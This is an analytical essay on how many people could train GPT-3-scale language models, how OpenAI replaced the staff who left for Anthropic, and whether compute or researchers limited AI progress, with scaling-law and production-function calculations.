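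| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Team and resources | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and Recurrent AI | April 2021 | 207 | Support from a state-backed laboratory; about a sixth of GPT-3's compute | Clearly weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 | Company with about $13 billion in assets and a new supercomputer | Uncertain, perhaps equal |
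| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 | Start-up that had raised about $34.5 million | Roughly equal |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 20 authors | Apparently better |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021, a year after training | 280 | 80 authors | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | Volunteers using donated computing time | Weaker |
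| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 67 authors | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | Core team of 11; about $6 million of compute | Roughly equal on tests |
| BLOOM | BigScience, which the company Hugging Face started | July 2022 | 176 | Open collaboration with a French computing grant worth about $3.4 million | Broadly similar, but covers many languages |

The earliest of the papers, *PanGu-α* (2021), came out 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. Two more Chinese models followed that year: Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, with 245 billion parameters, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from Baidu, with 260 billion. By the end of 2021, seven groups besides OpenAI had trained a model larger than GPT-3. Google, Meta and BigScience brought the number to ten by the following summer. Child seems to be the only GPT-3 author who worked for any of these groups.

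The sizes of these teams give a rough estimate of how many people had hands-on experience. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* counts 73 people across the core teams whose size could be estimated, including 25 for GPT-3. This is a minimum because it leaves out several of the models. If each of the ten other groups had 10 to 25 people who understood the work, there were 100 to 250 such people outside OpenAI and Anthropic. About 25 more worked at those two companies. Some people were still learning at the end of 2021, because PaLM, OPT-175B and BLOOM were unfinished. About 200 is a reasonable central estimate for that date.

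Most groups staffed the project with existing employees. Their success suggests that large companies had suitable staff, but it doesn't show that higher pay would have brought in many more from outside. Teams that fail rarely publish a paper about it, so nobody knows how many tried.

Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind built in the two years after GPT-3's publication involved a company that did machine-learning research and had over $10 million in capital. Universities may have had the skill but lacked the computers, in which case counting successful teams understates how many people could have done the work.

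### Bigger models that were not better

Several of these models were larger than GPT-3 without being more capable, usually because their developers trained them on too little text. A useful approximation is that training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For GPT-3, which learned from 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. PanGu-α had more parameters but used only about 5 × 10²² operations, so

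D = 5 × 10²² / (6 × 207 billion) ≈ 40 billion tokens

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published a formula for what this does to the loss. They fitted it to many smaller training runs while developing a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model and however much text it learns from. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the text does. Putting in the published or estimated figures gives these predictions:

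| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 207 | 40 | 2.19 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 1.99 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 1.94 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.92 |

By this formula, a three-billion-parameter model would have matched PanGu-α if it had been trained on as much text as GPT-3. The comparison is loose, because PanGu-α was trained mainly on Chinese text and the formula ignores differences in text quality. But it explains why training China's first 200-billion-parameter model was less impressive than it sounds. Huawei's team had shown that they could spread a huge model over many chips, but not that they could sustain a training run as long as GPT-3's.

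The formula also shows that GPT-3 was too big for the amount of text OpenAI gave it. A model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens would have had the same predicted loss for a third of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended very large models and fairly modest amounts of text, so this was a substantial correction to their scaling laws. The correction came 26 months after their paper, from a group that included none of them. Others could evidently do this kind of research too, although they had the first paper to build on. Jack Rae, who led the group behind Gopher and Chinchilla, was working for OpenAI by February 2023, according to Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*.

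### Paying for inexperience

The number of people who could build a model of GPT-3's size also depended on how much money they could afford to waste. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2022, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to reproduce GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, it estimates that four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion parameters.

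Skill saves money because experienced teams get more out of each chip and have fewer failed attempts. Let U be the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a team achieves, K the total compute divided by the compute for the final run, and P the price the team pays as a share of the ordinary rental price. Then

compute bill = base cost × K × P / U

The base cost is what the final run would cost at the ordinary rental price if the chips always worked at full speed. It is about $0.8 million for GPT-3's amount of compute on the Nvidia A100 chips that Google rented out in 2022.

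| Team | U | K | P | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers who each have a year's experience | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team pays almost nine times as much as the best one, though part of the difference is the price of renting rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic's first funding round could have paid for the most expensive version many times over, so the company did not strictly need GPT-3 veterans to build another GPT-3.

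Experienced researchers mattered more for the next, larger models. If a model took ten times as much compute, the same multiples would give bills of $10 million for an experienced team and $86 million for an inexperienced one, and few investors would give beginners $86 million. The inexperienced team's multiple might also be higher at that size, because the team would have fewer published examples to follow.

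Free software made experience less important for the smaller models. Nvidia first released its Megatron-LM code in September 2019, and AI21, EleutherAI, BigScience and Meta all later used it. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that a graduate student who had replicated GPT-2 thought a high-school student could do the same with this code and enough money. That would surely be an exaggeration for GPT-3. Sid Black, who did most of the work on EleutherAI's model, found Megatron-LM very fast but frustrating to use and extend.

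### Meta's training log

OPT-175B was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, and Meta published the team's 114-page log of the work. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) credits five people with building the training infrastructure and ten with running and monitoring the final training run. None of the paper's 19 authors had worked on GPT-3.

The team did have relevant experience, though. Susan Zhang, who planned the project, had earlier scaled up reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI, according to Fu. Several of the others had recently trained models of up to 13 billion parameters at Meta, and larger "sparse" models, which use only part of the network at a time. OPT-175B was about 13 times the size of the largest ordinary model they had trained.

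The team had 1,024 A100 chips for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that draws on the log. This left little time for experiments, so they followed other teams' published settings as closely as they could. Even so, a bug in the tensor parallelism code wasted some early runs. Smaller test runs uncovered serious problems with the data, and the team abandoned one full-scale run partway through. Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so whoever was on duty had to decide quickly.

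The final run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes. At the speed the chips reached when everything worked, it would have taken about 33 days. It took 63 calendar days, or 56 by Zhang's count, so the machines made progress for only a little over half of the time.

Hardware failures explain part of this. Over two months, they forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times, which makes nearly two interruptions a day. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, removed those and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines, almost as many as the 124 the run needed (992 chips, eight to a machine).

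Other interruptions came when the loss shot up instead of falling. The team found they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. They also learned to recognise two warning signs. Values in the network's last layer would spike, and a scaling factor that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero would collapse. So they chose restart points where both looked healthy. At one stage they switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back.

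The GPT-3 paper contained nothing like this log, so Meta's engineers had to rediscover what they needed. They did it in a few months with about $6 million of compute, roughly an eighth of what GPT-3 had cost, though most of the saving came from newer chips.

OPT-175B was close to GPT-3 on standard tests. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three when the prompt contained no worked examples, and it lagged a little more when the prompt did. It was much better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech, but also more likely to produce toxic text, and it often repeated itself or failed to follow a direct instruction. Practitioners complained that it was considerably worse to use than they would have expected from its scores, so it was not quite a full replication. OpenAI had also improved its own models by May 2022, so Meta had caught up with where OpenAI had been two years earlier.

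Little of that two-year delay was due to a lack of skill. The project took an estimated 78 days from start to finished model, so it began about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper came out. For most of the delay, Meta had not assigned anyone to the job.

Within a few months, this one project had trained people whom other laboratories could hire. Myle Ott and Sam Shleifer, two of the five people who built the training infrastructure, had left Meta by the time the paper appeared. Neither is on the list of team members in Zhang's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

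### Coming from physics and software engineering

Before 2021 hardly anyone could have learned to train very large language models at a university, so almost everyone who did this work had started in another field. According to the Computer History Museum's *Susan Zhang*, Zhang had a mathematics degree and had worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos. She then built large data systems for Unity, which makes video game software, and later worked on chips that compute with light.

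Software engineers brought the skills that the OPT log shows to be so important. Keeping a job running on a thousand unreliable chips is largely a distributed computing problem, and engineers at internet companies had dealt with similar problems for years. Physicists routinely find simple laws in noisy measurements and judge how far to trust them beyond the data, which is most of what the scaling-laws research involved. Both groups still had to learn machine learning, but that was the part with the most textbooks, papers and free code.

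People could move into the field quickly. Ziegler told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he had spent about six weeks preparing for his OpenAI interview after dropping out of a doctorate at Stanford. By 2020 he had helped build GPT-3. OpenAI also ran six-month fellowships for people from other fields, and Google ran a year-long residency.

Anthropic's first recruits from outside OpenAI also produced important research quickly. At least 13 of the 30 authors on its February 2022 paper had come from OpenAI with the founding group. The others included Yuntao Bai and Sheer El Showk, both theoretical physicists, and Nelson Elhage, a software engineer who had worked at Stripe. Elhage was first author on a major paper about the inner workings of language models in December 2021, and Bai was first author on Anthropic's main RLHF paper in April 2022. Anthropic had existed only since January 2021, so neither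 could have worked there for much more than a year before his paper came out. But they had people such as Olah and Kaplan to learn from.

EleutherAI is the best example of people learning without such help. The group formed online in July 2020 and finished training its 20-billion-parameter model in January 2022. Black did more than half the work, and Stella Biderman, the next largest contributor, thought their experience with smaller models had helped a great deal. So a few self-taught people with donated chips took 18 months to build a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

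In these cases, a strong engineer or physicist needed up to six months to become employable, about a year to do valuable research and perhaps two years to help run training at the largest scale. All of these people succeeded, so the typical newcomer probably took longer, and some never succeeded.

### A range for the elasticity of supply

These delays are the main reason supply would have responded weakly to higher pay at first and much more strongly later. There appears to be no direct estimate of the elasticity of supply for 2021. To estimate it, an economist would look for an event that increased demand for these workers without making the work more attractive in other ways, then compare the rise in their numbers with the rise in their pay. GPT-3's success can't be used this way, because it made laboratories want more people and also made more people want to join. No statistical agency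 counted the people who could train large models, and their pay was mostly private, with much of it in shares that nobody could value reliably.

The alternative is to build up an estimate from its parts. Suppose pay for this work rises by 10% while pay elsewhere stays the same. Let N be the number of people already able to do it, M the number of others who could learn it in the time available, x the share of those whom the extra pay would bring in, and e the share of these who turn out to be good enough. The elasticity is the percentage rise in able workers divided by the 10% rise in pay:

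s = (M × x × e) / (N × 0.10)

The replication record suggests that N was about 200. The other values below are judgements. In the six-month case, M includes only people who had already trained fairly large models or run big computing clusters, because nobody else could have learned in time. In the three-year case, it includes a good part of the AI research community, as well as physicists and software engineers. In both cases, x ranges from 1% to 4% and e is one-half.

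| Time allowed | People who could learn (M) | Newcomers who succeed | Elasticity of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 700 | 4 to 14 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Three years | 5,000 | 25 to 100 | 1.3 to 5 |

The values of x are low because lack of experience, rather than pay, kept most people out. Laboratories already had plenty of eager applicants without the right experience, which they could get only on somebody's expensive computers. Higher pay would have drawn some qualified people from good jobs in other fields. It would also have made employers more willing to train beginners, since experienced staff would have cost more.

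The growth of the field gives a rough check on how high the elasticity could be. About 25 people had built a model of GPT-3's size in May 2020, and about 200 had worked on one by the end of 2021, a rise of 700%. Even if their pay had doubled, a rise of 100%, the elasticity would come out at 7. That is too high, because much of the growth came from companies that saw GPT-3 succeed and moved existing staff onto similar projects, which they would have done without any rise in pay. An elasticity above 5 therefore looks unlikely.

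If the elasticity of demand was between 0.5 and 1.5, these ranges imply a replacement share of 0.1 to 0.6 after six months and roughly 0.45 to 0.9 after three years. These estimates apply to people who could repeat something like GPT-3. Fewer people could lead the first attempt at a much larger model, and their supply probably responded less to pay, because each of them had to learn on a model near the frontier.

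## How OpenAI fared after the departures

OpenAI lost fifteen people, roughly a tenth of its staff, including three of the four who had run GPT-3's pre-training experiments. By August 2022 it had nonetheless trained GPT-4, which did better on standard tests than any language model its rivals had published. So OpenAI replaced them well enough to stay ahead. It is much harder to establish whether it would have moved faster if the group had stayed.

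### Who took over the work

No single person replaced Dario Amodei. Sutskever, who had led research with him, stayed, and Murati took over much of the management. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) named Murati chief technology officer and Brockman president, and wrote that Brockman was focusing on training the company's flagship systems.

Jakub Pachocki led the pre-training of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). He had already spent years at OpenAI, where he worked on a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. In 2018 OpenAI rented 128,000 ordinary processors and 256 graphics chips from Google for weeks at a time for that project. OpenAI therefore had a second group with experience of very large training runs, though not of language models. In May 2024 Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. When Murati left that September, Mark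 Chen, who had helped write the GPT-3 paper, became senior vice president of research, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024).

OpenAI hired an outsider, Jan Leike, to lead the alignment team that Christiano had left. Leike, who had worked at DeepMind, arrived at the start of 2021. Both men had worked on the main 2017 paper on RLHF, so Leike was one of the few other people who had helped invent the method. By March 2023 he shared the leadership of alignment with Ryan Lowe (Fortune, 2023).

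Meanwhile the company grew quickly. Hilton (2022), in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, gave approximate figures from inside the company for August 2022:

- 100 researchers working on capabilities
- 30 working on alignment
- 15 working on policy.

These 145 people were about half of OpenAI, so the company had about 290 people, up from somewhat more than a hundred when GPT-3 came out. On net, OpenAI had added about ten people for every one it lost to Anthropic.

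These hires may not have made up for the departures. OpenAI was growing so fast that it would have hired most of the newcomers anyway, so without the split it might have had both them and the fifteen people who left. The figures also don't show whether any of the newcomers was as good as Brown or Kaplan.

### Models from Codex to GPT-4

OpenAI's main language models of the next two years owed less and less to the people who had left.

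| Date | Event | Contribution of people who had left |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | OpenAI publishes Codex, a GPT model trained further on computer code | Kaplan, Joseph, McCandlish and Dario Amodei are among the paper's 58 authors |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions | Askell and Christiano are among the paper's authors |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 | Earlier published research |
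| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes pre-training | Earlier published research |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 | Earlier published research |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Earlier published research |

GPT-4 is a much better test than Codex of whether OpenAI had replaced the group. The group helped make Codex, but OpenAI credits none of the fifteen with any part of GPT-4.

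GPT-4 was a large advance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best model from another company, which Google had tuned for such tasks. It passed a simulated American bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's choice of which tests to report can't explain margins this wide.

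GPT-4's success also came mainly from pre-training, which the people who left had once run. The model did about as well on multiple-choice exams after pre-training alone as it did after RLHF. Pachocki told Fortune that its larger size and additional training data seemed to be part of the reason it made fewer factual mistakes.

The new team did more than reuse what Brown and his colleagues had built. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding all its deep learning software and had designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system and fixed the bugs it exposed. The GPT-4 training run that followed was the company's most stable yet.

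The rebuilding may show how capable the remaining engineers were, since they replaced the whole system with a better one. But they may have had to rebuild it partly because so many of the people who understood the old one had left. OpenAI hasn't said whether that was a reason, and it would have had to rewrite much of the system anyway to prepare for much larger models on new hardware.

The leavers' published research remained useful. To forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, the team fitted a curve to much smaller models:

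L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the small models. The number c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. The formula came from a 2020 paper whose first two authors, Henighan and Kaplan, had since joined Anthropic.

None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after the main run began, without looking at any results from that run, and the forecast was accurate. They then used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. The predictions were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

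The people who took over did original research on scaling too. In March 2022, Pachocki, Ryder and three colleagues at OpenAI, working with researchers at Microsoft, published a method for choosing a large model's training settings by experimenting on a small one. The method reduces the number of expensive trial runs, the kind of saving that had made Kaplan and McCandlish valuable.

### How much of the GPT-4 team was new

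The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and 18 of them appear on OpenAI's list of who did what on GPT-4. Of the other 13, eight had gone to Anthropic. The remaining five are Child, Dhariwal, Herbert-Voss, Subbiah and Ziegler, and at least one of them, Dhariwal, was still at OpenAI but working on image generation.

Of the 23 GPT-3 authors who did not join Anthropic, 18 (78%) worked on GPT-4, which gives a rough idea of normal turnover. If the eight who joined Anthropic had stayed at OpenAI and stopped working on its language models at the same rate as the others, about two of them would not have worked on GPT-4 anyway. The split therefore meant that about six fewer GPT-3 authors worked on GPT-4.

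The people in charge had changed much more than this suggests. OpenAI lists core contributors for each part of the project, and few of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Some people appear in more than one row of this table.

| Part of GPT-4 | Core contributors | GPT-3 authors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 18 | 3 (Berner, Hesse, Ryder) |
| Handling long texts | 4 | 1 (Winter) |
| Understanding images | 14 | 2 (Chen, Hesse) |
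| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | 0 |
| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | 2 (Agarwal, Krueger) |
| Deployment | 19 | 1 (Agarwal) |

Four people ran GPT-3's pre-training experiments, and only one of them, Ryder, worked on GPT-4, where he led the work on architecture and data. OpenAI credits 68 people with some part of GPT-4's pre-training, and nine of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

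But most of the core pre-training team had experience at OpenAI, though not with this kind of project. Eleven of the 18 had co-written the Codex paper, Berner had worked on GPT-3, and Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and David Farhi had worked on the Dota 2 system. So at least 15 of the 18 were at OpenAI by the middle of 2021, and many had already worked together. OpenAI replaced the people who left mainly by moving its own staff onto language models, which it could do within months because they already knew its computers and one another.

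This also means that some other project went without Pachocki and Sidor. If they had still been needed for reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have had to hire more people. One effect of losing the GPT-3 team may have been that OpenAI wound down or never began some robotics or game-playing research, which couldn't be seen by looking at GPT-4.

OpenAI hired some people who had trained large models elsewhere. Trevor Cai, who was responsible for GPT-4's training speed, had worked on Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. Jack Rae, who had led that research, helped test GPT-4. Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus came from Google and had leading roles in GPT-4's reinforcement learning. Ben Wang and Leo Gao had built open models with EleutherAI's volunteers, and Wang later led the design of GPT-4's attention mechanism for long texts.

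By hiring Cai and Rae, OpenAI extended the chain of vacancies to DeepMind, which then had to find people of its own. Wang and Gao, by contrast, had taught themselves outside the big laboratories, so hiring them added to the number of people working at the frontier. The list gives no arrival dates, so we can't tell from it which kind of hire was more common in the crucial first year.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the GPT-3 paper credits 31 people, whereas the GPT-4 list is much broader and includes lawyers, press officers and people who negotiated contracts. A longer list makes a team look newer even if the same few people did the most important work. Comparing only the core contributors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an outsider can't tell from a title such as "execution lead" how much depended on the person who held it.

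### How much safety work OpenAI lost

Safety research is harder to judge by its products, but OpenAI's remaining and new staff produced a good deal of it. By August 2022 they had published a system that answers questions by browsing the web, a method for summarising whole books, models that criticise their own answers, and InstructGPT. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, cited this work to correct the impression that the company had given up on aligning systems too capable for people to supervise.

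Hilton also disputed the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone to Anthropic, since none of the seven on the main team had. A reader replied that this was literally true but misleading, because OpenAI had employed many safety-minded people in other jobs, including engineering, and a substantial number of them left for Anthropic or elsewhere. The reader had heard that Amodei took two of the company's four best engineers, but stressed that this was second-hand.

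Another reader suggested weighing the departures by seniority, by which measure OpenAI had lost much more, including the heads of alignment, interpretability and policy. The reader also pointed out that OpenAI had since hired Leike, as well as Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo to think about the longer-term future, and admitted looking much harder for departures than for arrivals. Hilton did not contest the details and added a note that the figure for the seven did not fully describe the split.

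The three were partly measuring different things. By August 2022, OpenAI had more than recovered its numbers in alignment research, with about 30 people compared with the seven once on the main team. The two figures cover slightly different jobs, but the growth is too large for that to matter much. The readers were thinking of influence. A vice president who worries about safety can delay a product, which thirty researchers without such an ally may be unable to do. Leike arrived as the head of a team, whereas Amodei had been in charge of research.

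Interpretability, Olah's field, is the clearest case in which OpenAI did not fill the gap left by the departures. Hilton confirmed that most of this research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team were still there, but most of them had moved to other work. OpenAI evidently had people with the right skills, but either it lacked someone to lead them or its managers did not value the subject enough to look for a leader. Hilton believed that the leadership would enthusiastically welcome any sufficiently talented researcher who wanted to start a new line of alignment work. If that is correct, OpenAI lacked people who, like Olah, could lead such work.

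Hilton's account calls for some caution because he was an OpenAI employee at the time, and Altman and Murati reviewed a draft. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of its claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The headcounts and his report that interpretability research ended are probably accurate, because colleagues could easily have contradicted them and the second hardly flatters OpenAI. His statements about what the leadership cared about deserve less weight.

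### The worry about new directions

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who took scaling seriously early on, describes in *Is OpenAI OK?* having worried since 2021 that OpenAI would end up good at scaling up a known method but poor at finding the next one. Gwern thinks OpenAI's advantage in 2020 was taste. The company had much less money than DeepMind or Google, but Radford, Sutskever, Kaplan, Amodei and Christiano recognised which ideas were about to work and bet on them.

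If that is right, GPT-4 is little evidence of how replaceable the people who left were. Once GPT-3 had shown that bigger models were better, any rich company could keep enlarging them, and OpenAI could grow more successful for years before it missed a change of direction. Gwern gives the example of Baidu. Its researchers published a paper on scaling laws in 2017, more than two years before Kaplan and McCandlish did, but the company did not become a leader in large models.

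Gwern adds that safety researchers have often produced advances in capabilities, with RLHF the best-known example. A company that drives them away may therefore lose some future ideas, even if its next few products don't suffer.

The worry that OpenAI lost its taste is hard to test because, as Gwern acknowledges, good results fit both a healthy company and one relying on its old ideas. Gwern's essay was also written after Sutskever left in 2024, and much of it concerns the turmoil of the preceding months. Even if OpenAI did lose its taste, the founding of Anthropic would be only one of several possible causes.

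OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 is one good piece of evidence against the worry as it stood in 2021. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before it answers. This was a change of direction, because it improved results by giving the model more time to think as well as by making it bigger, and other laboratories soon followed. OpenAI names seven leaders of the research, including Pachocki, Sidor and Chen. All seven had worked on GPT-4, and none had gone to Anthropic.

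The o1 project shows that OpenAI could still find an important new idea after losing Amodei and Kaplan, though it may have found fewer than it otherwise would have, or found this one later. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have managed with none of the people Gwern lists, because Sutskever was one of o1's foundational contributors.

### The first Claude

The people who left were building their own model over the same period. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the first version of Claude was trained in the spring of 2022. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, says training ended in the summer. Both may be right, since a company can finish pre-training in the spring and turn the model into a usable chatbot in the summer. Both dates are before ChatGPT's release and around the time OpenAI trained GPT-4.

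Anthropic was less than two years old then and had roughly 50 employees, about a sixth as many as OpenAI. According to Perrigo, Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. Amodei knew GPT-3 well, so this is some evidence of Claude's quality, but he was no longer at OpenAI when it developed GPT-3.5.

The public could not compare the two companies' models at the time, because Anthropic kept Claude for safety research. It began deploying Claude in 2023, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very commercially expensive" and saying he had feared starting an arms race. This account flatters Anthropic, but the company had already given most of it in March 2023, when it had much less of a reputation to protect.

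By the end of 2022, researchers who had once worked together at OpenAI were split between two companies, and each company had trained a model well beyond GPT-3. This supports both sides of the argument about replaceability. OpenAI trained GPT-4 without the people who left, which suggests that it could replace them. But Anthropic's development of Claude suggests that they were unusually good at starting a laboratory, because few new companies of that size reached the frontier so fast.

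The split may not have doubled the field's output. Anthropic must have spent much of 2021 building tools that OpenAI already had, and in 2022 the two companies were solving many of the same problems separately. Users gained nothing directly from Claude while it was private. If the people who left would otherwise have been working on GPT-4, the split could even have delayed public releases in 2022, while giving the field more capacity in later years.

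### How fast an undivided OpenAI would have moved

We can only estimate how fast OpenAI would have moved if the group had stayed, and one starting point is the time between its models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 fifteen months later. GPT-4 finished training 27 months after that, in August 2022. At the earlier pace, GPT-4 would have been ready a year sooner, in August 2021.

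At least part of the year had causes other than the departures. OpenAI and Microsoft had to design and build a new supercomputer, and the team chose to train GPT-3.5 first to test it. Better staffing might have shortened the software work, but the machines could not have been ready much sooner. Two gaps between models are also too few to establish a normal pace, and each new model took more work than the last.

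A simple sum shows why a moderate delay would be invisible. Suppose the departures slowed OpenAI's work by a fraction x for m months, and that staff rather than machines set the pace throughout. Then

delay = x × m

In the earlier example, a team that lost its shared experience produced about 13% less. If OpenAI had a loss of that size for a year, GPT-4 was delayed by about a month and a half, and an undivided OpenAI would have finished it in late June 2022. If the loss was 40%, the delay was nearly five months, and an undivided OpenAI would have finished in March. Both possibilities are consistent with everything OpenAI has published.

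The departures are unlikely to have weakened OpenAI severely, because it later outperformed Google and DeepMind, which had not lost such a group. Those rivals published stronger models than GPT-3, including PaLM in April 2022, but GPT-4 was ahead of all of them. A delay of a few months could still have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI's lead was longer than that and Google had its own reasons for moving slowly.

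Competition from Anthropic, a new rival run by OpenAI's former head of research, could also have sped OpenAI up by leading it to spend more or release earlier than it had planned. OpenAI's record after 2020 therefore combines the harm from losing the group with any speed the competition added.

Money makes all of this harder to read. Microsoft followed its first $1 billion with another $2 billion by the end of 2022. With that much behind it, OpenAI could have made up for weaker staff by buying more compute. If the new team got 30% less out of each hour of computing than the old one would have, it would have needed

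1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

times as much computing to train the same model. GPT-4 could then have been just as good and arrived on the same day, at a cost 43% higher. Outsiders have no way to check, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety.

Anthropic had raised $124 million by May 2021, a small fraction of what OpenAI had received, and Gwern takes its later success with less capital as a sign of where the talent went. He may well be right, but Anthropic's founders had also learned from expensive experiments that OpenAI paid for, and they could use two years of published research and better chips than GPT-3 had run on. A fair comparison of the two teams would need the compute each used on its 2022 models, including failed runs, and neither company has published those figures.

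## Whether people or computing power limited progress

A laboratory can make up for weaker staff by buying compute only if compute can substitute for skilled researchers. If OpenAI already had more promising ideas than chips to test them on, losing fifteen people would mainly have meant that the remaining researchers waited less for chips. The departures would have done much more harm if OpenAI had spare chips and few people who knew what was worth running on them.

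*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, compute for training and data as separate inputs, any of which can run short while the others are plentiful. Compute for experiments matters most here, because researchers use it to find out which of their ideas work.

### Compute and labour in one formula

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

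Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and r (unrelated to the replacement share) sets how easily one input replaces the other. The usual measure of that ease is the elasticity of substitution:

s = 1 / (1 − r)

If s, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory short of one can get by with more of the other. If s is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. If s is zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

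Take a laboratory with half as much compute as would match its staff, so that K is 0.5 and L is 1. It then loses a tenth of its labour, roughly the share of its staff that OpenAI lost. If s is 2.58, r is 0.612 and

before: (0.5 × 0.654 + 0.5 × 1)^1.633 = 0.733

after: (0.5 × 0.654 + 0.5 × 0.938)^1.633 = 0.689

The loss slows progress by about 6%. If s is 0.1, r is −9, and the same loss slows progress by only about 0.03%, because compute was what limited progress. Over a year, the first laboratory falls about three weeks behind and the second about three hours.

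The result changes completely if compute is plentiful. This table shows how much progress slows when L falls from 1 to 0.9:

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute scarce (K = 0.5) | Balanced (K = 1) | Compute plentiful (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

A low elasticity means that whichever input is scarce limits progress, whether that is researchers or compute. In the bottom right-hand case, no amount of extra compute would make up for the people who left.

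L measures useful work, not the number of people. If each person in the tenth who left had done the work of three colleagues, together they supplied a quarter of the labour. The loss is then about 15% in the top left-hand case and about 25% in the bottom right-hand case. But with scarce compute and an elasticity of 0.1, the loss would be only 0.3%, even with people this productive leaving.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

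Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated s from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to pay. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can do part of what employees do. For a company that keeps its costs down,

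ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/c) + constant

where w is pay and c is the price of compute. The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's best model, and those get more expensive as models grow. The number a company can afford is

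E = x × (research compute / training compute)

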